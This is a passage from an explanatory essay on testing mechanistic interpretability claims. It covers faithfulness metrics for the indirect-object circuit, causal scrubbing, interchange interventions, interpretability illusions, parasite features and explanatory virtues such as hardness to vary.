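For example, once the other three S-inhibition heads have been removed, removing head 8.10 (head 10 of layer 8, counting from zero) lowers the score from 1.01 to 0.24. At the other extreme, two of the backup heads change the score by only 0.04. All 26 heads pass if the threshold is 1 per cent of the model's score, but that threshold is low. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which turns such criteria into statistical tests, found that two published circuits could lose 20 per cent of their connections with little effect on how well they approximated the model.

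Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, with no backups and no negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, so anyone judging by faithfulness alone would have preferred it and missed the backups. The naive circuit was less complete when they knocked out random subsets or whole classes of heads, but both circuits did about equally badly when they searched for damaging subsets.

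Wang and colleagues tested the explanation by using it to design sentences that should make the model fail. If the model finds the subject by looking for a repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors, as in "John and Mary went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". On sentences of this type, the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence was about the subject instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the extra length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that somebody could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. They also noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis did not cover.

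### The ablation is part of the claim

Later researchers have mostly kept Wang and colleagues' account of the main heads but trust the 87 per cent score less. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then repeated the faithfulness test on Wang and colleagues' circuit with small changes in procedure.

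Wang and colleagues had defined the circuit as a set of connections between heads, at particular positions in the sentence, but had tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, which fits that definition better, the median score rose well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when they took replacement activations from individual three-name sentences instead of using averages, and fell again when they ablated every position. Using more sentences to compute the averages raised the scores.

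The order of the arithmetic also affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging each across the prompts and then dividing gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt (75 and 200) and then averaging gives 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the same circuit by calculating the percentages first.

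Scores also varied widely around the average. On a few prompts the circuit scored tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points. Scores were consistently higher when the subject's name came first in the sentence. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend also reporting the worst case.

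Often no single ablation is the correct one, because the choice of ablation partly decides what task the circuit has to perform. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that reports what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x. The transformer was compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known in advance. One of its connections carries only the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys this information, so a circuit tested that way must include the connection, but the circuit can omit it when tested by patching from another input, because the position information is the same in every input.

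This also matters for automated searches. One method, ACDC, patches each connection in turn, starting from the output, and drops those whose effect falls below a threshold. An earlier comparison had found that ACDC and two other methods recovered the tiny model's circuit imperfectly, but its answer key was based on zero ablation, while the methods used patching. When the key was also based on patching and all three methods worked on connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

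The same choice arises in the indirect-object task. Zero ablation would require the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name, whereas mean ablation would not. A score of 87 per cent therefore means little unless the researcher says which ablation was used.

The circuit's fame also makes it harder to use as a test of AI systems that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the main classes of heads from the published work. The answer wrongly credits the work to Anthropic and describes the S-inhibition heads as lowering the subject's logit, whereas Wang and colleagues found that they redirect the name movers' attention. Even so, a system could evidently name most of the right parts from memory without investigating the model.

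### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests an explanation's list of parts but not the roles it assigns to them. If somebody swapped the descriptions of the name movers and the S-inhibition heads, the circuit would still score 87 per cent. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022) describes a way to test the roles too.

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about what the parts of a model compute. The researcher states the hypothesis as a diagram of the model's computation, a simpler diagram of what its parts supposedly compute, and a matching between the two. If the hypothesis is right, many activations should be interchangeable. For example, if a part only checks whether a number is above 3, replacing its activation for 8 with its activation for 5 should make no difference. The researcher makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all at once,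 and measures how much worse the model performs.

Take a model that receives three numbers and should answer "yes" if either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the procedure works backwards from the output:

1. D should be "yes", so pick a random input for which D should also be "yes", such as (8, 0, 4).
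2. For (8, 0, 4), A should be "yes" and B should be "no". Pick a random input for A whose first number is above 3, such as (9, 2, 1), and one for B whose second number is not, such as (1, 2, 6).
3. A supposedly ignores the second and third numbers, so replace those with numbers from another random input. Do the equivalent for B.
4. Compute C on a random input.
5. Give D the resulting activations of A, B and C, and record the model's loss, meaning its error against the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

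After many repetitions, the researcher compares the average loss with two reference points:

performance recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the untouched model, and L_shuffled is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled among the inputs. Redwood Research takes all replacement activations from real inputs because averaging can produce a value that the network never would.

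If performance drops, the model was using some difference between inputs that the hypothesis treated as irrelevant. Redwood Research tested the two-head account of induction described earlier, using a two-layer model with no MLPs. The account recovered only 35 per cent of performance on web text where induction was likely to help. A revised hypothesis recovered 86 per cent. It let the second-layer head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let the head's queries and the information it copies depend on first-layer output at the same position, and added a special case for three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. The two-head account may be fine for simple sequences such as A B C A B, but it misses much of what the second-layer head relies on in ordinary text.

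However, part of that improvement may have come from making the hypothesis less specific. Each revision let more information through and so ruled out some swaps that the earlier hypothesis had allowed. In the extreme case, a hypothesis that everything in the model matters allows no swaps and recovers 100 per cent, but explains nothing. A high score is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis is still specific.

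A false or incomplete hypothesis can pass for other reasons too. If every name in the data starts with a capital letter and no other word does, then "this head detects names" and "this head detects capitals" allow exactly the same swaps. (The next section discusses the wider problem of rival explanations that score equally.) A hypothesis can also score better by leaving out a part that works against the behaviour, as the negative name movers do, because the remaining parts then look more effective than they are. Random swaps can separate errors that normally occur together, so the errors partly cancel and the scrubbed model performs better than it should. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most, which would expose some of these omissions.

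A few months after causal scrubbing was published, one of its developers wrote in the comments that they had thought they knew how to interpret its scores but were actually "pretty confused about this". One of the developers later called the results for the indirect object circuit mediocre, and added that causal scrubbing had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. Others have had better results with it on very small models. A low score still seems to be good evidence that a hypothesis is missing something, but nobody has shown how high a score has to be before we can rely on the hypothesis.

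### Formulas for a standard report

Barez and colleagues propose that researchers report the same set of measurements whatever method they use. For a set of parts S and a score such as the logit difference, they define:

necessity = 1 − (average score with S replaced) / (average score of the intact model)

sufficiency = (average score with everything except S replaced) / (average score of the intact model)

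If the intact model scores 4.0, but 3.0 without a set of parts S and 3.6 with only S working, then S has a necessity of 0.25 and a sufficiency of 0.9. This suggests that other parts can do the same job as S. Wang and colleagues found that the whole circuit had a sufficiency of 0.87, while the three name movers had a necessity of only 0.05 because of the backups. Barez and colleagues advise comparing both figures with those for random sets of parts of the same size.

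The next measure applies to methods that reconstruct activations, such as sparse autoencoders:

unexplained variance = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the real activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. Suppose h is (3, 1) on one input and (1, 3) on another, so the average is (2, 2). If the reconstructions are (2.5, 1) and (1, 2.5), each has a squared error of 0.25. The squared distance from each real activation to the average is 2. The unexplained share of the variance is therefore 0.25 / 2, or 12.5 per cent.

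Stability across random seeds shows whether a method finds the same thing each time it runs. With K runs, it is the average similarity between the results Fᵢ and Fⱼ of every pair:

seed stability = Σ Align(Fᵢ, Fⱼ) / K(K − 1), summed over all i ≠ j

Suppose three runs return heads {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 6, 7}. Define the similarity of two runs as the number of heads they share divided by the number of distinct heads across both. The first two runs have a similarity of 3/5, and each has a similarity of 2/6 with the third, so stability, the average of the three similarities, is about 0.42. The individual results are more useful than this average because they show that heads 1 and 2 appear in every run.

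Barez and colleagues define "completeness" as the share of the behaviour that an explanation accounts for. They measure it by unexplained variance, by how much of the model's performance remains when reconstructions replace the real activations, and by coverage, the share of prompts on which ablating the named parts has more than some minimum effect. Wang and colleagues instead call a circuit complete if it and the full model still behave alike after the same parts are ablated in both.

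In the model with two identical sub-circuits, an explanation that lists only one has a sufficiency of 1, yet it fails Wang and colleagues' test as badly as possible. Coverage would catch this case, because removing the listed sub-circuit has no effect on any prompt. But coverage could miss a weaker backup. If removing the listed parts lowers the score by 1 on every prompt and the minimum effect is 0.5, coverage is 100 per cent, even if other parts contribute most of the score. The survey also uses "faithfulness" differently, to mean whether a method's importance scores match the measured effects of interventions. Its nearest equivalent to Wang and colleagues' faithfulness is sufficiency.

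### Error terms in attribution graphs

In 2025 Anthropic published a method for drawing circuits that handles the unexplained part differently. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researcher replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a small number of active features. Each feature can write to its own layer and to later ones. For a single prompt, an attribution graph shows these features as nodes and the direct influences among them and on the output as connections.

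The transcoder only approximates the MLP's output. If the MLP's real output at some position is m and the transcoder's is m̂, the error is m − m̂. The graph includes this error as a separate node for each layer and position, so that the features and errors together add up to exactly what the model computed. An error node has outgoing connections but no incoming ones, because the method doesn't explain what produced the error.

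Suppose m is (4, 2) and m̂ is (3, 2), so the error is (1, 0). A later feature that reads only the first number gets 3 from known features and 1 from the error node, so a quarter of its input from this MLP is unexplained. A feature that reads only the second number is unaffected by the error. Testing a circuit by mean ablation gives one overall shortfall for everything the circuit leaves out, whereas an attribution graph shows where each unexplained contribution comes from and what it feeds into.

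The method has two drawbacks. First, the graph always reproduces the model's output on that prompt because the errors fill in whatever the features miss, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. Second, the errors cover only the MLPs. The method holds each head's attention pattern fixed at what it was on the prompt, so the graph doesn't explain why a head attended where it did, and no error node marks the omission. In the indirect object circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, and an attribution graph could leave out that step even if it had no error.

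### Which gaps show where to look

The backup heads are the clearest case of a gap that led to a better explanation. Wang and colleagues had disabled every head they knew to copy names, and the model still copied names. They therefore knew to look for heads that copy names when the known ones are disabled, and they could find them by repeating an earlier experiment. A large error node is nearly as useful because researchers know its layer, its position and the features it influences, though they still have to work out what it contains. They can use the difference in scores between sentences that put the subject first and sentences that put it second to choose which prompts to compare, but not which heads to examine.

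The 13 per cent shortfall in faithfulness does not show researchers what to correct. It could come from missing heads, from the choice of ablation, or from large errors in both directions that mostly cancel out. The naive circuit had a smaller shortfall, so a researcher who tried only to reduce that number might have removed the backups and the negative name movers and made the explanation worse. Unexplained variance and seed stability have the same weakness when reported only as overall figures. The subsets that exposed the circuit as incomplete do point to specific heads, but Wang and colleagues still could not use them to correct the circuit.

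Researchers can sometimes trace an explanation's overall shortfall to its source by adding claims one at a time. Redwood Research did this with a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. The first claim was that three heads pass the important information to the output. The second described how two of those heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third described how the remaining head checks the nesting. The first and second claims together recovered 88 per cent of performance, the first and third recovered 84 per cent, and all three recovered 72 per cent. Adding the third claim to the first two therefore lowered the result by 16 points, and adding the second to the first and third lowered it by 12, so both accounts need improvement. If a claim's effect changes a great deal under a different ablation,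 though, the researcher should first settle which task the circuit is supposed to explain.

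## When incompatible explanations pass the same tests

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions of a model leave only one possible value for it. Suppose every customer in a café buys one tea and one bun and pays £5. The receipts show that the two prices add up to £5, but the tea could cost £1 or £4, and another thousand receipts of the same kind wouldn't help. A receipt for a tea alone would reveal both prices.

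Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the idea to neural networks. They treat an explanation as an algorithm and the places in the network where it runs, and ask whether only one explanation ever meets the field's usual criteria. They call two explanations incompatible if they cover the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but differ in the algorithm or in where it runs.

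### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

A researcher can test whether a network runs a certain algorithm by changing an intermediate value in both and checking whether their answers still agree. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small example. The input is four numbers, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match (x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or if neither does. The proposed algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (B₁), then whether the second pair matches (B₂), and answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are the same.

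The network's first layer has four neurons, which compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃). The first two are equal only when the first pair matches, so together they correspond to B₁, and the other two correspond to B₂. Later layers compare the two pairs and output 0 for "yes" and a small positive number for "no".

The answer for the inputs (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 0) is "no", because in each, one pair matches and the other doesn't. If we run the algorithm on the first input but give B₁ the value it has on the second, both pairs count as matching and the algorithm answers "yes". In the network, the first two neurons have the values (1, 0) on the first input and (0, 0) on the second. Copying (0, 0) into the first run also changes the network's output to "yes". Neither input produces "yes" by itself, so this agreement between the network and the algorithm is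 decent evidence that the two neurons play the same role as B₁.

This swap is called an interchange intervention. It is activation patching with a matching swap in the algorithm. An algorithm H is a causal abstraction of a network L if the two agree under every permitted intervention i:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention. Running the altered network and then translating its state must give the same result as running the altered algorithm. In practice, researchers sample some swaps and report how often the outputs agree, a measure called interchange intervention accuracy.

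In a trained network, the value of B₁ may be spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore apply a reversible map φ to the activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and undo the map. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to look for the φ, usually a rotation, that makes the network agree with the algorithm most often. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on a version of this task, in which earlier work could not match groups of neurons to B₁ and B₂ until it rotated the activations. They conclude that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps are allowed.

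### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to search very thoroughly, and they did so using the two usual methods of finding explanations.

The first way to explain the network is to locate a circuit and then interpret it. The researchers listed every possible circuit, ran each with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that still gave every answer correctly. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. Each circuit had 536 valid sets of labels on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

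One neuron can have two labels. For example, a neuron might output 0 when neither of its two inputs is on, 1 when one is, and 2 when both are. It is an OR gate if outputs of 1 and above count as "true", and an AND gate if only 2 counts. Whether each label holds depends on the neurons that come after.

The second way is to choose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Of the 56 formulas of suitable depth that compute XOR from AND, OR and negation, Méloux and colleagues tested two, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They tried assigning each formula's intermediate steps to every possible group of neurons, and found 159 assignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, including some for each formula.

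As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. Any of these, combined with all the earlier layers, is a working circuit for the full network.

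These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Some of the 85 circuits may be copies of others with harmless connections added, and some may be backup routes that a complete explanation would list together. Some of the labels may be artefacts of allowing only logic gates, since the neuron in the example above is really counting. The 159 assignments are harder to dismiss, because two different algorithms matched the same network under every swap.

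### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

If φ can be any reversible map at all, passing the test means very little. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task, at least for swaps that use values from real inputs. The proof makes five assumptions:

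- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer
- at every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for all the algorithm's variables
- the network does the task correctly

Because of the second assumption, the network's exact input can be identified from its activations. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore act as a lookup table. For every combination of inputs, it can set the swapped activations to values that make the network output the algorithm's answer, so the map itself carries out the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues accept that this is extreme overfitting.

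Trainable maps come surprisingly close to this. Sutter and colleagues tested the indirect-object task on Pythia, a family of language models, using sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the subject was the first or the second person named. At every size, a non-linear map reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights, which had learned nothing and could not work out who gave what to whom.

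During training, the largest model began to master the task at around step 3,000. The most complex map scored almost perfectly both before and after that point, while a linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's own ability. An analyst who looked only at the trained model would have seen the complex map's excellent scores and had no reason to doubt them. Running the method on a random network is therefore an easy and valuable control. This kind of control has also revealed problems with other methods. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that some popular ways of highlighting the important pixels in an image gave similar results whether or not the model had been trained.

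One good reply to the theorem is that it only shows that a suitable map exists, and a map fitted to some inputs may fail on others. Sutter and colleagues found low accuracy when they tested their maps on sentences with names that were not in the maps' training data. A real account of how a model keeps track of the subject ought to work for new names. Trained maps also fell short of the theorem in another experiment, where an algorithm that begins by copying the first item never got much above 50 per cent with any map. The researchers suspect that their map was too small.

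The other reply is to allow only simple maps. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that had been shown to represent a causal variable non-linearly, so linear maps are a reasonable default. But small recurrent networks do use non-linear representations, which a researcher who allows only linear maps will miss. The dilemma in Sutter and colleagues' title is that linear maps may overlook what a network does, while unrestricted maps will find whatever explanation is being tested. Nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow.

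### A direction that only seems to matter

Linear maps can mislead as well. The simplest one picks out a single direction v, and patching along it changes only the part of the activation that lies in that direction:

h_new = h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

Here h_B is the activation on prompt B, and p_A and p_B are the two prompts' projections onto v. Makelov and colleagues showed that even if the model then behaves on B as if it had read A, v may not carry whatever distinguishes the two prompts.

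Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, and later layers read only the second. The output is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. The first number differs between the prompts but has no effect on the answer, and the second, which could change the answer, is 0 both times. So nothing in this layer explains why the model answers A and B differently.

We can now patch from A into B along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections of A and B onto v are about 0.71 and −0.71, so the patch adds (1, 1) to (−1, 0) and gives (0, 1). The second number rises from 0 to 1, and the model's answer changes. Patching from B into A gives (0, −1) and pushes the answer the other way. The patch itself creates this effect, even though the results make the diagonal look like a switch that the model uses to distinguish A from B.

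This can easily happen inside an MLP, because the matrix that maps its activations to the residual stream sends many directions to zero. In the indirect-object task, Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to carry the position of a name, although Wang and colleagues' circuit makes almost no use of that layer. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further experiments on the mechanism supported that one. Other researchers had noticed that a small edit to a layer's weights can change a fact in a language model whether or not the layer seems to store it. The illusion may explain this, since Makelov and colleagues showed that such an edit can work by activating a dormant route of this kind.

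Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. According to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), they argued that even a direction the model really uses may lie partly where later layers can't read it. For example, if the outputs in the two-number case were (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the diagonal would be the right direction, even though the first number still has no effect. Méloux and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues also argued that their method's explanations remain useful because they let people predict and control the model.

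The first point is correct, but we can tell the two cases apart by patching only the number that later layers read. In cases like Wu and colleagues', that number goes from −1 to 1 and the answer still changes, while in the illusion it stays at 0 and the answer doesn't change. Makelov and colleagues also argue that such directions probably exist in every MLP layer between two parts of a model that pass a feature to each other, and it's hard to believe that the model uses all of them.

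Sutter, Yao and their co-authors found a broader version of the problem. They invented a grammar rule that no competent model of English should follow: masculine subjects take "is" and feminine ones take "are". They then found a linear map for a Pythia model that let them shift the verb between singular and plural by swapping in a different gender for the subject. The map had joined a direction that distinguishes genders to an unrelated direction that controls verbs, creating what they call a parasite feature.

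The same thing can happen with a more plausible hypothesis. Somebody adding 27 and 64 carries a one, and a model might too. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found a map that let them switch off the "carry" and so turn 91 into 81. But when they deleted the two dimensions they had found with the map, accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent when they deleted random pairs of dimensions. The model hardly needed the supposed carry to add. The researchers acknowledge that other parts might have compensated for the loss, but a plot of the two dimensions gave further evidence against the carry. Ordinary activations all lay in a neutral region, and only the swaps moved them out of it. For a genuine feature, such as whether a subject is singular, ordinary activations already lie in the region that produces the corresponding answer.

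### Two proposals from 2026

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, think interpretability researchers should adopt a practice from economics, where researchers are expected to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway. For sparse autoencoders, one is that the learned dictionary matches the features the model uses. Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, how they identified the cause, what they assumed, how they tested at least one assumption, and how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

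They audited ten well-known papers. None had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. By their coding, none contained a full test that could have refuted its causal claim, and three contained a partial one. Five treated a good score on a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without explaining why the score should identify the cause, and three more did so with caveats. The other two, including Makelov and colleagues' paper, studied how such scores mislead, and they treated the score and the causal claim as separate questions.

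The audit is weak evidence about the field, because Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand and only one person coded them. Some of the coding is also harsh. It marks Wang and colleagues' paper as having no such test, although the paper reports the search that showed their circuit was incomplete. In a follow-up with 30 papers, two people worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show what is missing from the full texts. They agreed only 57 per cent of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. But the case for disclosure doesn't depend on these numbers, because the carry example shows what can go wrong when nobody checks for a dormant route.

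Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, proposes a harder test for claims about what an attention head does. Researchers often assign a head a role after showing that removing it damages a behaviour, that its activation contains the relevant information, and that restoring the activation repairs the damage. Quirke also requires that moving the activation to another prompt moves the computation with it.

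Quirke tried this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. One case, in Alibaba's Qwen model, looked very promising. Removing five attention heads cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 6.5 on questions about adding and subtracting times, and by at most 1.6 on other kinds of prompt. Restoring the activation of the most important head over the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Quirke then moved that head's activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, which made the answer that addition would give about 3.3 times more probable.

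Without a control, this result would suggest that the head carries an instruction to add. But when Quirke took the activation from a prompt that required the same computation as the target, the equivalent score also rose, by a factor of 3.8. The head was evidently carrying a broad mixture of information about the prompt. Quirke ran the fourth test on eight heads or sets of heads that had passed the first three, and reports that all eight failed. Either the transfer had almost no effect, it pushed the answer the wrong way, or the controls had just as large an effect.

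A failed transfer doesn't prove that no head carries an instruction, because the test might miss one. To check, Quirke took a direction known to represent a task and added it to prompts that left the task unclear. The success rate rose from 27 to 80 per cent, so a similar method can detect an instruction in that setting. When the prompt explicitly asked for something else, the same direction had no effect. He overrode an explicit request in a tiny model he had trained himself, but only in one of three training runs, and by changing the residual stream rather than a head. He ran the full set of controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type. The results are good evidence that the first three tests don't establish the fourth claim, but much weaker evidence about what the heads do instead.

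### Accepting more than one explanation

Several explanations of the same thing can all be true if they describe it at different levels, as when one describes a neuron's firing and another describes its ion channels. Physicists also use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention this example and suggest that interpretability researchers might settle for explanations that predict or control a model's behavior well enough for a stated purpose.

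This is sensible, but it doesn't cover the cases above. Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed, so their competing explanations all describe the network at the same level. Rival accounts of a network also usually differ in some of their predictions, unlike the two versions of mechanics. Researchers can use the carry direction to lower the tens digit of Llama's answers, but removing that direction doesn't take away the model's ability to add. An explanation that is good enough for one purpose can therefore be false in a way that matters for another, so researchers need to say which purpose they tested it for.

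When the purpose requires a single explanation, preferring the simplest may still not identify one. It didn't in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

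## Criteria for preferring one explanation and for revising it

When two explanations pass the same tests, a researcher may have other reasons to prefer one. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) collects such reasons from several philosophers of science and applies them to neural networks. The paper calls them explanatory virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. It gives formulas for most of them so that researchers who use the same word measure the same thing.

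### Explanatory virtues

In these formulas, E is an explanation, x_T is the data its authors already had, x_I is data that came later, and P(x | E) is the probability that E gives to x:

- accuracy: P(x_T | E)
- fruitfulness: P(x_I | E)
- precision: the average of log P(x | E) over the data we would expect if E were true
- unification: the average, over the same data, of log [P(x | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × …)]

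Accuracy and fruitfulness differ in the same way as a model's scores on its training data and on test data.

An explanation is more precise when it makes riskier predictions. Suppose a researcher is about to run ten patching experiments. One explanation gives each patch an even chance of switching the predicted name, and another gives each patch a 90 per cent chance. Their precisions are −10 and −4.7 bits. The second explanation also loses more accuracy when a prediction is wrong. Its log accuracy is −4.7 if nine of the ten patches work, but −17.4 if only five do. The first explanation's log accuracy is −10 in both cases.

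Unification measures how much better an explanation E predicts observations jointly than separately. Suppose that under E, two heads are either both active or both inactive, with equal probability. Each head then has a probability of 1/2 of being active. Multiplying the two separate probabilities gives 1/4 for both being active, but the joint probability under E is 1/2, an improvement of one bit. A high score is not enough by itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite an analysis of conspiracy theories, which connect seemingly unrelated facts unusually well but have to be very complicated to do so.

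Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three kinds of simplicity. Parsimony depends on the number of things an explanation refers to, so an explanation with three attention heads is simpler than one with ten, even if each of the three needs a page of description. Conciseness is the length of the explanation in bits. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. A network's weights can be simple by that measure, because a short training script can regenerate them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the field still has to work out which measure suits explanations of networks.

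Three more virtues of an explanation have no score: it must not contradict itself, it must be falsifiable, and it is better if it appeals to general laws about neural networks. Such laws can connect one mechanism to others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wonder whether cataloguing every feature in one model is much different from naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how beetles evolved.

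They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and hardness to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. The brute-force explanation, which records every step a network takes, is accurate, precise, consistent and falsifiable, but it lacks these three virtues. It is as complicated as the network, predicts nothing new and is easy to vary, since a small change to one weight typically makes no difference to performance.

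Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate four methods on a written three-grade rubric. Clustering groups inputs or activations and represents each group by a typical member. It simplifies a network and makes testable predictions, but does not trace causes. Sparse autoencoders do better because one dictionary has to account for every activation in a layer. They get only a middling grade for being hard to vary, because researchers could freely change the features that barely affect the model's output, and often enlarge the dictionary without much justification. Circuit analysis does well on accuracy and causes, but poorly on unification and general laws, because researchers usually explain one circuit at a time.

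Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highest. These turn an explanation into a proof about the model's performance, but nobody yet knows how to get informative proofs for much larger models. Jaburi has co-written papers on compact proofs and Ayonrinde has co-written work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so ratings by other people would be useful.

### Hardness to vary

The physicist David Deutsch argued in 2011 that a good explanation should be hard to vary as well as falsifiable. He gave the example of the Greek myth that winter comes when the goddess Demeter is sad because her daughter Persephone is visiting Hades. The myth is falsifiable because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, which is false, since Australia has summer during the Greek winter. But a believer could replace any of the characters, or the reason for the visit, and still predict the same seasons. The real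 explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year, and changing the tilt in this explanation would change its predictions.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a definition. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc is accuracy and k is a measure of complexity. A local maximum means that no explanation within a few edits of E scores higher. An edit inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps symbols. If both terms are in bits, an addition is worth making only when it improves the fit by more bits than it costs to write down.

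Suppose a researcher has checked whether an SAE feature is active on each of 200 words, and wants to describe when it is active. Her descriptions draw on a vocabulary of 1,024 words, so each word takes 10 bits. She assumes that any description predicts correctly 90 per cent of the time. A correct prediction then takes 0.15 bits (−log₂ 0.9) and a mistake takes 3.32 (−log₂ 0.1), so correcting a mistake saves 3.17 bits.

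She starts with the explanation "months", which makes 20 mistakes. The feature is also active on ten weekdays and six language names, such as "Dutch", and it is inactive on four uses of the verb "march". The table shows the hv totals of some alternatives, and the lowest total is best.

| Description | Cost of the words | Mistakes | Cost of the predictions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| months | 10 | 20 | 93.8 | 103.8 |
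| months or weekdays | 30 | 10 | 62.1 | 92.1 |
| months or weekdays or languages | 50 | 4 | 43.1 | 93.1 |
| months or weekdays except march | 50 | 6 | 49.4 | 99.4 |
| capitalised in English not French | 50 | 0 | 30.4 | 80.4 |

Adding "or weekdays" to the explanation "months" takes 20 bits but saves 31.7, so the longer explanation is better. Adding "except march" as well would take another 20 bits and save only 12.7. Adding "or languages" would save 19.0, slightly less than the 20 bits it would take. "Months or weekdays" is therefore hard to vary by these edits.

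That verdict depends on the language. If the vocabulary had only 64 words, each word would take 6 bits, and both of the additions she rejected would be worth their added length. Changing the language alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount could easily outweigh everything else in a description three words long. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers have to use a substitute.

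Whether an explanation is hard to vary also depends on which edits count as small, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't define formally. If a researcher may insert only one word at a time, she can't change "months" to "months or weekdays", because the intermediate step, "months or", is meaningless. "Months" might then count as hard to vary too.

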